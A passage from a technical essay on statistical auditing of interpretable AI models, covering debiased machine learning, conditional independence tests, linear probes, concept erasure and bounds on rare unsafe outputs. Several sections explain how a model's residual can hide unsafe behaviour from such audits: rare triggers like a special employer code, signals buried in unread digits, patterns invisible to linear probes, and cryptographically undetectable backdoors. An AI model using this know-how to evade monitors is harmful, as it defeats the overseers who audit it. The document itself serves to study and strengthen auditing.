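Now suppose the estimates are off by arbitrary functions of $X$, so that we use $\ell + ta$ and $m + tb$. At the true $\theta$, the expression in braces becomes $U - ta + t\theta b$, and the last factor becomes $V - tb$. Multiplying out, the left side equals

$$\mathbb{E}[UV] + t\,\mathbb{E}[-aV + \theta bV - bU] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[ab - \theta b^2].$$

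The first term is zero because $U$ averages zero whatever $D$ and $X$ are. The second is zero because $a$ and $b$ depend only on $X$, and both $U$ and $V$ average zero at every value of $X$. Only the $t^2$ term remains, so the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero at $t = 0$. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, means that small errors in the nuisance component have no first-order effect on the equation for $\theta$.

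Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues also give a version that uses estimates $\hat\eta$ and $\hat m$. Its bias is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat m(X) - m(X))(\hat\eta(X) - \eta(X))\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[V^2]}.$$

Suppose $m(X)$ and $V$ each have a mean square of 1, and both estimates have a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The naive bias is of the same order as the error and can reach 0.1/2 = 0.05. The orthogonal bias is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both errors shrink to 0.01, the limit on the naive bias falls to 0.005 and the limit on the orthogonal bias falls to 0.0001.

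Sampling noise in $\theta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The bias becomes negligible by comparison if both nuisance errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 observations, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, so the errors in this example would be borderline.

That rate is easier to reach than $1/\sqrt n$, but Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, note that no known method reaches it for a high-dimensional nuisance function without some simplifying structure. They also revisit a study of how the pay for an online task affects the time it takes to fill, where $X$ includes the text of the task description. The estimates varied a lot between reasonable choices of machine-learning method. Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik (2017), in *Orthogonal Machine Learning*, show that equations with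 a second-order version of the property need only a rate of $n^{-1/6}$, which is about 0.22 at 10,000 observations. In the partially linear model, such equations exist only if $V$ is not normally distributed.

Using the same data to fit $\hat\eta$ and to estimate the effect of $D$ is a second source of bias. Suppose a model overfits, so that for every applicant in its training data, $\hat\eta(X)$ equals $\eta(X)$ plus a tenth of $Y - \eta(X)$. (This is one case of an example that Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues construct.) Subtracting $\hat\eta$ from $Y$ then also removes a tenth of the effect of $D$, so an effect of −40 is estimated as −36, even with a perfect $m$.

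The remedy is cross-fitting, which learns the nuisance functions on one half of the sample and estimates $\theta$ on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. For applicants outside the training half, the error in $\hat\eta$ depends only on $X$, so its product with $V$ averages to zero.

Ahrens and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a related problem, where the true effect was zero and six of the 200 candidate variables were informative for predicting $D$. They used orthogonal equations both with and without cross-fitting. Without cross-fitting, boosted trees gave an average estimate of 0.37, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02, and the intervals contained zero 95.9% of the time.

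### Why protection for θ means silence about η

The orthogonal equation comes from geometry. In statistics, the score for a parameter is the rate at which an observation's log-likelihood changes as the parameter changes. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the score for $\theta$ is $UD/\sigma^2$, and the score for a small change in $\eta$ in the direction of some function $h(X)$ is $U h(X)/\sigma^2$.

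The nuisance tangent space is the collection of all scores that come from changing the nuisance while $\theta$ stays fixed. The efficient score is what remains of the score for $\theta$ after subtracting its closest match in that space. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) compares this to least-squares projection, with scores in place of data columns. The closest match to $UD$ is $U m(X)$, so the efficient score is

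$$\frac{U\,(D - m(X))}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is, apart from the constant, the function inside the orthogonal equation, evaluated at the truth. *Semiparametric theory* (2017) explains that the efficient score also determines the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples.

The efficient score is constructed to be uncorrelated with the effect of every small change in $\eta$. This protects the estimate of $\theta$ from mistakes about $\eta$, but it also makes that estimate nearly useless for learning what $\eta$ contains.

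Knowing $\theta$ reveals little about $\eta$. For example, two lending systems might both subtract 40 points per missed payment, so the true $\theta$ is −40 in both. System A is the original scorecard, and its $\eta$ is everything on it except missed payments. System B is the same scorecard with 300 points added for one employer code, which one applicant in 10,000 has.

A machine-learning model of $\eta$ could miss the employer code and still do well. Its error from the missing bonus has a root mean square of $300 \times \sqrt{1/10{,}000} = 3$ points. If the estimate of $m$ has an error of 0.1 missed payments and $V$ has a mean square of 1, the missing bonus biases $\theta$ by at most about 0.3 points, so the researcher still reports a value very close to the correct −40.

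System A never lends to a bankrupt applicant, but System B lends to any bankrupt applicant with the special employer code and no missed payments. The guarantee for $\theta$ holds equally well in both systems.

### The condition that interpretable models usually violate

Partialling out needs $D$ to vary among inputs that share the same $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)] > 0.$$

If $X$ determines $D$, then $V$ is always zero, and every value of $\theta$ solves the orthogonal equation. With several readable variables, their surprises must also have no exact linear relationships among them. Robinson proves that, given his other assumptions, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the large-sample guarantee.

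Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, compare US bank holding companies with assets of $50–250 billion to those with $10–50 billion after a 2018 change in regulation. Since asset size defines the two groups, including a bank's exact size in $X$ makes its group perfectly predictable and leaves nothing to compare.

Software may still return an answer. A machine-learning model won't predict $D$ perfectly even when $X$ determines it, so the estimated surprise $D - \hat m(X)$ is not quite zero. Habibnia and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore identification. In large samples, the estimate tends to

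$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(m - \hat m)(\ell - \hat\ell)]}{\mathbb{E}[(m - \hat m)^2]},$$

which compares the mistakes of one machine-learning model with those of another and has no necessary connection to $\theta$.

Interpretable AI models usually have this problem. In FINDR, the linear formula and the neural residual both take the applicant's file as input. In a concept model with a side channel, the concept scores and the side channel both come from the same image. In an SAE, the features and the residual are both functions of the activation vector. In each case, fixing the residual's input also fixes the interpretable features.

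Robinson explicitly rules out such cases because of the non-uniqueness described at the start of the previous section. His example is a regression on a single variable in which the readable part is the first few terms of a Taylor expansion and the unknown function accounts for the remainder.

There are exceptions. If the lender's network reads only job history, and applicants with identical job histories differ in missed payments, then $\theta$ is identified. $\theta$ can also be identified when the network's input contains some information about $D$. For example, if $D$ can be positive or negative and the network reads only $D^2$, the sign of $D$ still varies for a given $D^2$, so $\theta$ is identified.

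Researchers can also create the variation themselves when the architecture allows it. In a concept model that feeds both a concept score and a side channel into its final layer, they could overwrite the score with random values while keeping the image the same. This would measure how the final layer responds to the score, but it wouldn't show what the side channel contains.

No published work seems to apply this semiparametric theory to the residual of an interpretable AI model. A brief literature search found only general papers in statistics and econometrics, but that isn't enough to rule out such work. The failed identification condition may partly explain its apparent absence.

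### What the readable coefficients estimate instead

When $\theta$ has no unique true value, a regression on the readable terms still estimates something. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of readable terms. The coefficients of the best linear approximation to $f$ are

$$\beta(P) = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\phi f],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs. Statisticians call these projection parameters. They exist whether or not $f$ is linear, and they are the large-sample version of the coefficients that orthogonalization produces.

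Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that the projection parameters depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if the true function is nonlinear in the readable terms. So the readable coefficients stay the same across all input distributions only when the residual is zero everywhere.

Take a model that subtracts $10D^2$ points for $D$ missed payments, and fit a straight line to it in three populations:

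| Missed payments in the population | Points per missed payment | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −10 | 0% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally often | −40 | 8% |
| 3 or 4 | −70 | 0% |

An auditor who sees only applicants with zero or one missed payment can fit a line perfectly, and it shows a mild penalty. For someone with four missed payments, the line predicts a deduction of 40 points, but the model subtracts 160. Buja and colleagues point out that a narrow range of inputs hides misspecification. They add that with many variables, two populations can differ in ways that are almost impossible to detect from summaries of each variable alone.

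*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a regression quantity as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of inputs. An auditor can therefore fit the readable part on several quite different populations and compare the coefficients. If they differ by more than sampling error, the residual contains something systematic. If they don't, the auditor has learned only about those populations, and an employer code that appears in none of them could still trigger a bonus.

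An AI model's output often contains no noise, but the fitted coefficients can still have sampling error, because two samples of inputs from the same population generally give different best-fitting lines when $f$ is nonlinear. The usual formula for standard errors ignores this and can give values that are too large or too small. In data on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues compared it with a "sandwich" formula that allows for nonlinearity. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one for the share of industrial property and 0.58 times the usual one for median income.

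An auditor who regresses a model's output on named concepts can get a valid confidence interval for each coefficient, given enough data and the right formula. Each interval describes the best linear summary of the model on one distribution.

### Making the residual the target

In semiparametric theory, the number of interest can also be some property of the residual. For this case, we treat the whole scorecard as the readable part, so System A has no residual and the residual $r$ in System B is just the 300-point bonus.

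Some properties suit the theory well. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Riesz Regression* (2021) gives a criterion for targets that are linear in an unknown regression function $r$. There has to be a weight function $v(X)$ with finite mean square, called a Riesz representer, for which

$$\text{target} = \mathbb{E}[v(X)\,r(X)].$$

The overall average of $r$ gives every input a weight of 1. The average over a group that makes up a share $p$ of all inputs gives each input in the group a weight of $1/p$ and every other input a weight of zero, so the mean square of the weights is $1/p$. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the standard error of the group average is $1/\sqrt p$ times that of the overall average. That factor is 10 for a group containing 1% of inputs and 100 for a group containing one in every 10,000 applicants.

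The value of $r$ at a single point of a continuous input space is the limiting case as $p$ goes to zero. No weight function with finite mean square exists for it, so the $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee no longer holds. As Robinson notes, an estimate at one point has to rely on the data near that point, which are a vanishing fraction of the sample.

The average of $r^2$ isn't linear in $r$, but small fitting mistakes have no first-order effect on it either. With noisy outcomes, it equals the mean squared error of the readable fit minus that of the best possible prediction from $X$. Each fit minimizes its own squared error, so a root-mean-square mistake of 0.1 in either one changes its mean squared error by 0.01.

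The maximum of $r$ is different, because it isn't an average of any kind. Here is how adding the bonus changes several properties of the residual:

| Property of the residual | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average square | 0 | 9 |
| Share of applicants with more than 100 points | 0% | 0.01% |
| Maximum | 0 | 300 |

If the employer code became ten times rarer, the first three differences would shrink by a factor of ten, but the maximum would stay at 300. For any sample size, we can choose a code so rare that the sample will almost certainly contain nobody with it. The data then look the same whether the maximum is 0, 300 or 3,000. Without an extra assumption, such as a limit on how quickly $r$ can change between similar inputs, no estimator can distinguish these cases.

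Even the well-behaved targets need a lot of data. A random sample of 10,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody with the special code. In that case the estimated average, the estimated average square, and their estimated standard errors are all zero. With a million applicants, about 100 would have the code, and the estimated average would be 0.03 with a standard error of 0.003.

Unlike an economist, an AI auditor can choose any input and compute $r$ exactly, if the residual is built into the model or comes from subtracting a readable approximation. The auditor therefore doesn't need to estimate $r$ statistically at a known input. Finding the maximum is still hard because nobody knows which inputs to try.

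The auditor can also count violations directly by running the lending system with and without $r$ on the same applicants and comparing how many bankrupt applicants get loans. That difference is an average, so ordinary sampling theory applies. The auditor can use it to answer the safety question as long as the requirement allows a small rate of violations.

### How much could unexplained variation change an estimate?

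Economists have a related worry, that some variable missing from their data would change their conclusions. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, bound the damage from such an omitted variable, which we can call $A$. Let $\theta$ be the coefficient of $D$ in a partially linear regression that includes both $X$ and $A$, and let $\theta_s$ be the coefficient when $A$ is missing. Then

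$$|\theta - \theta_s| \;\le\; \rho\,\sqrt{R_Y^2\,\frac{R_D^2}{1 - R_D^2}}\;\times\; S.$$

The scale $S$ is the standard deviation of what $D$ and $X$ leave unexplained in $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of what $X$ leaves unexplained in $D$. Researchers can estimate $S$ from the observed data with double machine learning, but they have to assume the other quantities, which are limits. $R_Y^2$ is the largest share of the unexplained variance in $Y$ that $A$ could account for, and $R_D^2$ is the same for $D$. $\rho$ limits how strongly the two errors from omitting $A$ correlate, and setting it to 1 covers the worst case.

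Suppose the estimated effect of a missed payment is −40 points, 30 points of standard deviation remain unexplained in the score, and one missed payment of standard deviation remains unexplained in $D$. Then $S = 30$. If $A$ accounts for at most 10% of each, the bound is

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9}} \times 30 \approx 3.2,$$

so the true effect lies between about −43 and −37. If $A$ could explain everything that remains in the score, but still only 10% of what remains in missed payments, the range widens to −50 to −30. To reduce the effect to zero, $A$ would have to explain at least 64% of the remaining variation in missed payments.

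The actual change can be much smaller than the bound. For example, if $A$ is normally distributed around zero, $D = A^2$ and $Y = \theta D + A$, then $A$ accounts for all the unexplained variation in both $D$ and $Y$. Omitting $A$ still causes no bias, because $A$ and $A^2$ are uncorrelated. But no tighter bound holds in general, because when the unexplained parts of $Y$ and $D$ are normal with constant variance, some possible $A$ always fits the observed data and reaches the bound.

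One could use this bound to ask how far a concept's estimated effect might move if the analysis also included whatever the residual encodes. A small unexplained variance makes $S$ small, which tightens the bound. But if the residual can encode anything about the input, and the concept is a function of the same input, then the omitted information could predict the concept perfectly. In that case $R_D^2 = 1$ and the bound is infinite, because the identification condition fails again. The bound is only informative if the auditor has a reason to think that the residual contains little information about the concept.

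Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues extend their formula to other targets, including the effect of a change in the distribution of inputs. It always expresses the bias as the average product of two errors, and the bound comes from limiting the size of each. The same step works directly on a residual whose mean square is known. For any group that makes up a share $p$ of all inputs,

$$\bigl|\text{average of } r \text{ in the group}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}}{\sqrt p}.$$

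In System B, the root mean square of $r$ is 3 points, so the average shift is at most 3 points over all applicants and at most 30 points in any group containing 1% of them. For a group of one in 10,000, the limit is 300 points, which is the shift that applicants with the special employer code receive.

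## Whether a test can show that the residual carries no safety information

A bound on the residual's size still leaves room for harm. An auditor might hope for something stronger: evidence that the residual has nothing to say about violations, so that reading the interpretable part is enough. Draw an input at random. Let $Z$ be the values of the readable part (the lender's card total, say, or an SAE's features), let $e$ be the value of the residual, and let $S$ be a safety label that equals 1 if the output breaks the safety requirement and 0 otherwise. The auditor hopes that

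$$P(S = 1 \mid Z, e) = P(S = 1 \mid Z).$$

If this holds, someone who knows $Z$ can't predict violations any better by also looking at $e$. Statisticians then call $e$ and $S$ conditionally independent given $Z$, and write $e \perp S \mid Z$.

Conditioning on $Z$ can decrease or increase how much the residual $e$ helps to predict $S$. A residual that contains a weaker copy of an SAE's weapons feature predicts weapons requests, but a reviewer who reads the feature already has that information. A residual that helps to predict $S$ only in combination with $Z$ is more worrying. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that applies here: let $Z$ and $S$ be independent coin flips, and let $e$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither $e$ nor $Z$ alone helps to predict $S$, but together they determine it.

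### Why no test works for every continuous readable part

A test takes $n$ inputs with their values of $Z$, $e$ and $S$, and either rejects conditional independence or doesn't. It has a 5% level if its false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which conditional independence holds. Its power is the chance that it rejects when $e$ adds information.

Good tests exist for ordinary independence. In one, the auditor shuffles the labels $S$ among the inputs many times and checks whether $e$ and $S$ are more strongly related in the real pairing than in the shuffled ones. To test conditional independence this way, the auditor would have to shuffle labels only among inputs with the same $Z$. If $Z$ is continuous, no two inputs share a value, so there are no labels to swap.

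Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test design avoids this problem. If $Z$ is continuous and a test has a 5% level, its power is at most 5% against any dependence. The auditor would do at least as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded and $S$ is a yes-or-no label.

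The proof hides the residual inside the readable part. Start with any distribution in which $e$ adds information about $S$. Round $Z$ and $e$ to finitely many digits, and append the digits of $e$ to $Z$, far behind the decimal point. If $Z = 0.52$ and $e = 0.37$, the new readable value might be 0.5200000037. Anyone who knows this number exactly can read off $e$, so $e$ no longer adds anything and conditional independence holds. But the data look almost the same as before. A test that often rejects the original distribution will therefore often reject the new one too, and there the rejection is a false alarm. (The full proof adds a little noise to make everything continuous, and shows that for any given test at least one such encoding works.)

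*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables, each made by adding separate random noise to the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number $C$. With the paper's numbers, the two variables have a correlation of about 0.89, and $C$ looks irrelevant to both unless someone checks that digit.

The theorem is less of a problem for a safety auditor than it first seems, because its hard cases are readable parts that contain information in digits nobody reads. If the thirtieth decimal of a feature reveals violations, conditional independence may hold, but a human reviewer learns nothing from that digit. This would be an extreme form of leakage, and rejecting conditional independence here would be a useful warning even though it counts as a false alarm. The auditor could therefore round $Z$ to the precision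 people use, for instance whether each feature is on or off.

### Assumptions that restore power

Rounding also makes $Z$ discrete, so the impossibility result no longer applies. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that for discrete $Z$, some tests keep their false-alarm rate within the chosen limit at every sample size and eventually detect any fixed dependence. These tests check for ordinary independence within each value of $Z$ and combine the results.

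In practice there are usually too many combinations of feature values for many inputs to match. Twenty on-off features have 1,048,576 combinations, so if 10,000 inputs fall evenly among them, only about 48 pairs of inputs will match. Rounding features to on or off can also create dependence between the residual and violations. Among inputs where the weapons feature is on, a weak copy of the feature in the residual still indicates how strongly it is on, and the chance of a violation may depend on that strength.

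A second option is to assume that the distribution of $e$ given $Z$ is known. The auditor can then draw fake residuals for each input from this distribution and check whether the real residuals relate more strongly to $S$ than the fake ones do. This assumption seems less far-fetched for AI models than for most subjects of statistics, because only the safety labels are expensive, and an auditor can run the model on as many unlabeled inputs as the budget allows to learn how $e$ varies with $Z$. But learning that distribution from data again requires some assumption about its shape.

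*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) and *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) both list smoothness as another option. If the distributions of $e$ and $S$ change slowly with $Z$, the auditor can shuffle labels among inputs whose values of $Z$ are merely similar. The auditor can't assume this, since the most worrying behavior might switch on abruptly as $Z$ changes.

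Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee: for each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate settles at 5% or below as the sample grows. Sutherland proves that no test with this guarantee can detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions where its power never ends up more than slightly above 5%. Two earlier papers had implied that such a test could detect every dependence, but their proofs were wrong.

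Sutherland also constructs a test that does better than chance against every dependence. It estimates a measure $\Delta$ of conditional dependence, and in large samples it rejects with probability

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\min\{1, \Delta/\delta\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the level and the auditor chooses the threshold $\delta$. At a 5% level, the test almost always detects dependence of size $\delta$ or more, detects dependence half that size 52.5% of the time, and detects dependence a hundredth that size about 6% of the time. Unfortunately, no sample size is large enough for all distributions, so the auditor can't know when these figures start to apply.

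### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a practical test, the generalised covariance measure, that works much like partialling out. It predicts both $e$ and $S$ from $Z$ with any regression method, then multiplies the two surprises for each input:

$$R_i = \bigl(e_i - \hat e(Z_i)\bigr)\bigl(S_i - \hat S(Z_i)\bigr), \qquad T = \sqrt n\;\frac{\text{average of } R_i}{\text{standard deviation of } R_i}.$$

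Under conditional independence, $T$ is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the test rejects at the 5% level when $|T| > 1.96$. If the residual has many entries, the auditor computes $T$ for each one and compares the largest with what chance alone would produce.

As in double machine learning, each regression can be fairly inaccurate, because the main requirement is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. The impossibility theorem still applies, but this requirement replaces an assumption about the whole distribution with one about prediction accuracy, which is easier to judge.

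Poor regressions cause false alarms. Shah and Peters simulated two variables that were each the same wiggly function of $Z$ plus separate noise. At each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations), they found a function wiggly enough to push the false-alarm rate above 5%. He, Pogodin and colleagues studied a more flexible relative of this test, which uses kernels (measures of similarity between data points) to search over many smooth functions at once. Its false-alarm rate was 21% in one of their simulations and 10% in another. If the auditor collects more test inputs but keeps the same imperfect regressions, the kernel test's false-alarm rate tends toward 100%.

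The generalised covariance measure can also miss real dependence, because it detects only the average of the conditional covariance over all values of $Z$. In an example by He, Pogodin and colleagues, two variables have a correlation of $\sin(C)$ at each value of the conditioning variable $C$. The correlation is strongly positive at some values and strongly negative at others, but it averages to zero, so the measure can't detect it with any amount of data. A weighted version multiplies each $R_i$ by a function of $Z$ and can detect this pattern if the weights suit it, but no weights can reveal dependence when the conditional covariance is zero at every value of $Z$.

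### A residual that defeats a linear probe

Let $e$ follow a standard normal distribution, independent of $Z$, and let the output be unsafe exactly when $|e| > 1$. That makes 31.7% of outputs unsafe. The average of $e$ is zero among both safe and unsafe outputs, so $e$ and $S$ have zero covariance, whatever $Z$ is.

| Rule for predicting a violation | Correct predictions | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
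| Always predict "safe" | 68.3% | 0% |
| Logistic regression on $e$ | 68.3% | 0% |
| Cutoff chosen by hand, $e > 1$ | 84.1% | 50% |
| Cutoff on the absolute value, $\lvert e\rvert > 1$ | 100% | 100% |

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the entries of its input. Researchers usually train one by logistic regression, which here gives $e$ a weight of zero and assigns every input a 31.7% chance of a violation. The rule in the third row is also linear, and it catches half the violations. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimizes a convex loss on the predicted probabilities instead of the number of mistakes.

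The generalised covariance measure passes this residual too, but would detect the dependence if the auditor applied it to $e^2$ instead of $e$. Shah and Peters allow such transformations as long as the auditor doesn't choose them by looking at the test data. But the list of transformations soon becomes unmanageable, as it does when adding products to the readable terms. A residual with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products. A small neural network would easily learn the absolute value in this example, but it might not learn a more complicated pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted behavior can evade every efficient test.

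### Removing the information instead of testing for it

An auditor who can't show that the residual lacks safety information could try to take the information out. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solve this problem exactly for linear predictors. They prove that no linear predictor of $S$ from $e$ can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss $L$, if and only if the average of $e$ is the same for both values of $S$. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality:

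$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(b + w^\top e,\, S)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(b + w^\top \mathbb{E}[e \mid S],\, S)\bigr].$$

If the two averages are equal, the right side is the loss of a constant guess.

Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing $e$ as little as possible:

$$e' = e - W^{+} P\, W\,\bigl(e - \mathbb{E}[e]\bigr).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales $e$ so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the direction that covaries with $S$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, the method removes at most one direction.

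This guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the formula. A linear probe trained on the same data is certain to find nothing, so its failure is no evidence about new inputs, as He, Li and colleagues point out. The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. In the $|e| > 1$ example, LEACE would leave $e$ unchanged because the averages are already equal. A training penalty on linear dependence, like the one in the language model Steerling-8B, has the same limit.

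Linear erasure can fail even against linear probes if the probes also take $Z$ as input. Suppose a readable warning flag $Z$ equals 1 for 80% of violations and 20% of other inputs, and let $e = Z - 0.6\,S$. The average of $e$ is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ for violations and $0.2$ for everything else, so LEACE again has nothing to remove. But subtracting $Z$ from $e$ gives $-0.6\,S$, which identifies exactly which outputs are unsafe.

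He, Li and colleagues found this problem in numerical representations of 19,237 chest X-rays, which were meant for diagnosing collapsed lungs. They wanted to remove information about whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers given only the representations could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though across all patients they predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have. The researchers' modified method removes the linear signal within each diagnosis group, but it needs labels for both variables and, like LEACE, covers only linear predictors.

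Erasure against nonlinear predictors is harder, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described it as largely an open problem. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but it assumes a representation with finitely many possible values and a known distribution. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti instead train a network to minimize a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence. On three text datasets, the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes scoring 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, and the new method brought them to about chance. Estimating the measure from a finite sample requires the dependence to be smooth, and the results get worse when the sample is unrepresentative.

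Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, erase a label while losing less of the other information than the method of Akbari and colleagues. They train one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the erased label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is fully independent of the label, the compressed version retains as much information as any independent version could. They don't prove that training reaches this point. After they erased gender from the language model BERT's representations of biographies, probes could guess a person's gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and their profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, the method of Akbari and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61%.

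Even perfect erasure of $S$ from $e$ would not change the coin-flip example, since $e$ alone is already independent of $S$ there. All these methods also need labeled examples, so an auditor can't erase information about a kind of violation that nobody has thought of or that doesn't occur in the data.

### Information that the model may not use

Safety information in the residual may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises this possibility for activations in general. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked SAE features both by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them, and found that many features important to the probe had little role in the behavior.

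Activations can also affect a model's output when probes find little information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, using probes and patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations to see whether the output changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations that represented the objects, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. So if a probe finds nothing in an SAE's residual, the residual could still influence unsafe behavior.

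### What a passed test supports

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a weaker quantity that auditors can estimate. An auditor chooses a family of probes, trains one on $Z$ alone and another on $Z$ and $e$ together, and compares their losses on new inputs. The difference estimates how much usable information $e$ adds for that family. For the residual with violations at $|e| > 1$, $e$ adds 0 bits for linear probes and 0.90 bits, which is all the uncertainty about $S$, for any family that includes the absolute value. A null result is most convincing for linear probes, because training reliably finds the best one. A neural probe might show no gain because its training went badly.

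The generalised covariance measure instead estimates the average conditional covariance. If both surprises (the regressions' prediction errors) have a standard deviation of 1, then with 10,000 inputs and accurate regressions learned on separate data, a 95% confidence interval for this average extends about 0.02 either side of the estimate. An auditor who gets an estimate near zero can rule out a large average linear relationship on the distribution the inputs came from.

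The auditor can also check how weak a signal the test would have caught by adding an artificial signal to $e$, such as a small shift whenever $S = 1$, and rerunning the test with weaker and weaker shifts until it stops rejecting. This gives a detection limit for signals of that form.

All these methods need violations in the sample. If 10,000 inputs produce none, $S$ is always zero, so there is no variation to predict and the residual passes every test. The auditor can still conclude with 95% confidence that the whole model violates the requirement on fewer than 0.03% of inputs from that distribution.

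## Numerical limits on what a small residual can do

An auditor who can't show that a residual is free of safety information can still measure how large it is. Suppose the readable part is safe with some room to spare, so that the full model breaks the safety requirement on an input only if the residual moves the output by at least $t$ there. Let $s^2$ be the residual's mean square. Every input with $|r| \ge t$ contributes at least $t^2$ to that average, so

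$$s^2 = \mathbb{E}[r^2] \;\ge\; t^2\,P(|r| \ge t), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(|r| \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{t^2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, unsafe behavior can occur on at most 1% of inputs. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that is up to 10,000 unsafe outputs a day.

No tighter limit follows from $s$ alone. A residual that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean square of exactly 0.01, so it reaches the limit. System B, the scorecard with 300 extra points for one applicant in 10,000, also reaches it, since $3^2/300^2$ is 1/10,000. Requiring orthogonality doesn't tighten the limit either, because the large values can alternate in sign so that they cancel against every readable term.

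Most residuals are probably much better behaved than this. If $r$ were normally distributed with mean zero and $s = 0.1$, its size would exceed 1 about once in $10^{23}$ inputs. We can't use the mean square to distinguish this residual from the one that is unsafe 1% of the time, because it is the same for both.

The average fourth power can distinguish the two residuals, since the same argument gives $P(|r| \ge t) \le \mathbb{E}[r^4]/t^4$. This bound is 0.03% for the normal residual and still 1% for the concentrated one. But the auditor has to estimate these averages from a sample, and if the sample misses the rare large values, as with System B's employer code, every estimate will be too low.

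### When the inputs change

The limit of $s^2/t^2$ holds for the distribution on which the auditor measured $s$. Call that distribution $P$, and call the distribution in use $Q$. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common the input $x$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q|r| = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w\,|r|\bigr] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]} \;=\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}.$$

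Here $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distribution shift that is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Without a shift, the average absolute residual is at most $s$. At a divergence of 99, the limit is ten times larger, so $s = 0.1$ no longer rules out an average absolute residual of 1.

A divergence of 99 can arise in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor analyzes a general-purpose model on a broad mix of text, 1% of which is about law, and a company then uses the model only for legal questions. Legal text becomes 100 times more common and all other text disappears, so $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ and the divergence is 99. If the residual were large exactly on the legal text, it would be large on every request the company sends.

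The same inequality applies to the rate of unsafe outputs:

$$Q(\text{unsafe}) \le \sqrt{P(\text{unsafe})\,(1 + \chi^2)}.$$

A model that fails on one in a million inputs during the audit could fail on up to 1% of inputs after a shift with a divergence of 99. For inputs with zero probability under $P$, the ratio $w$ is infinite and there is no bound.

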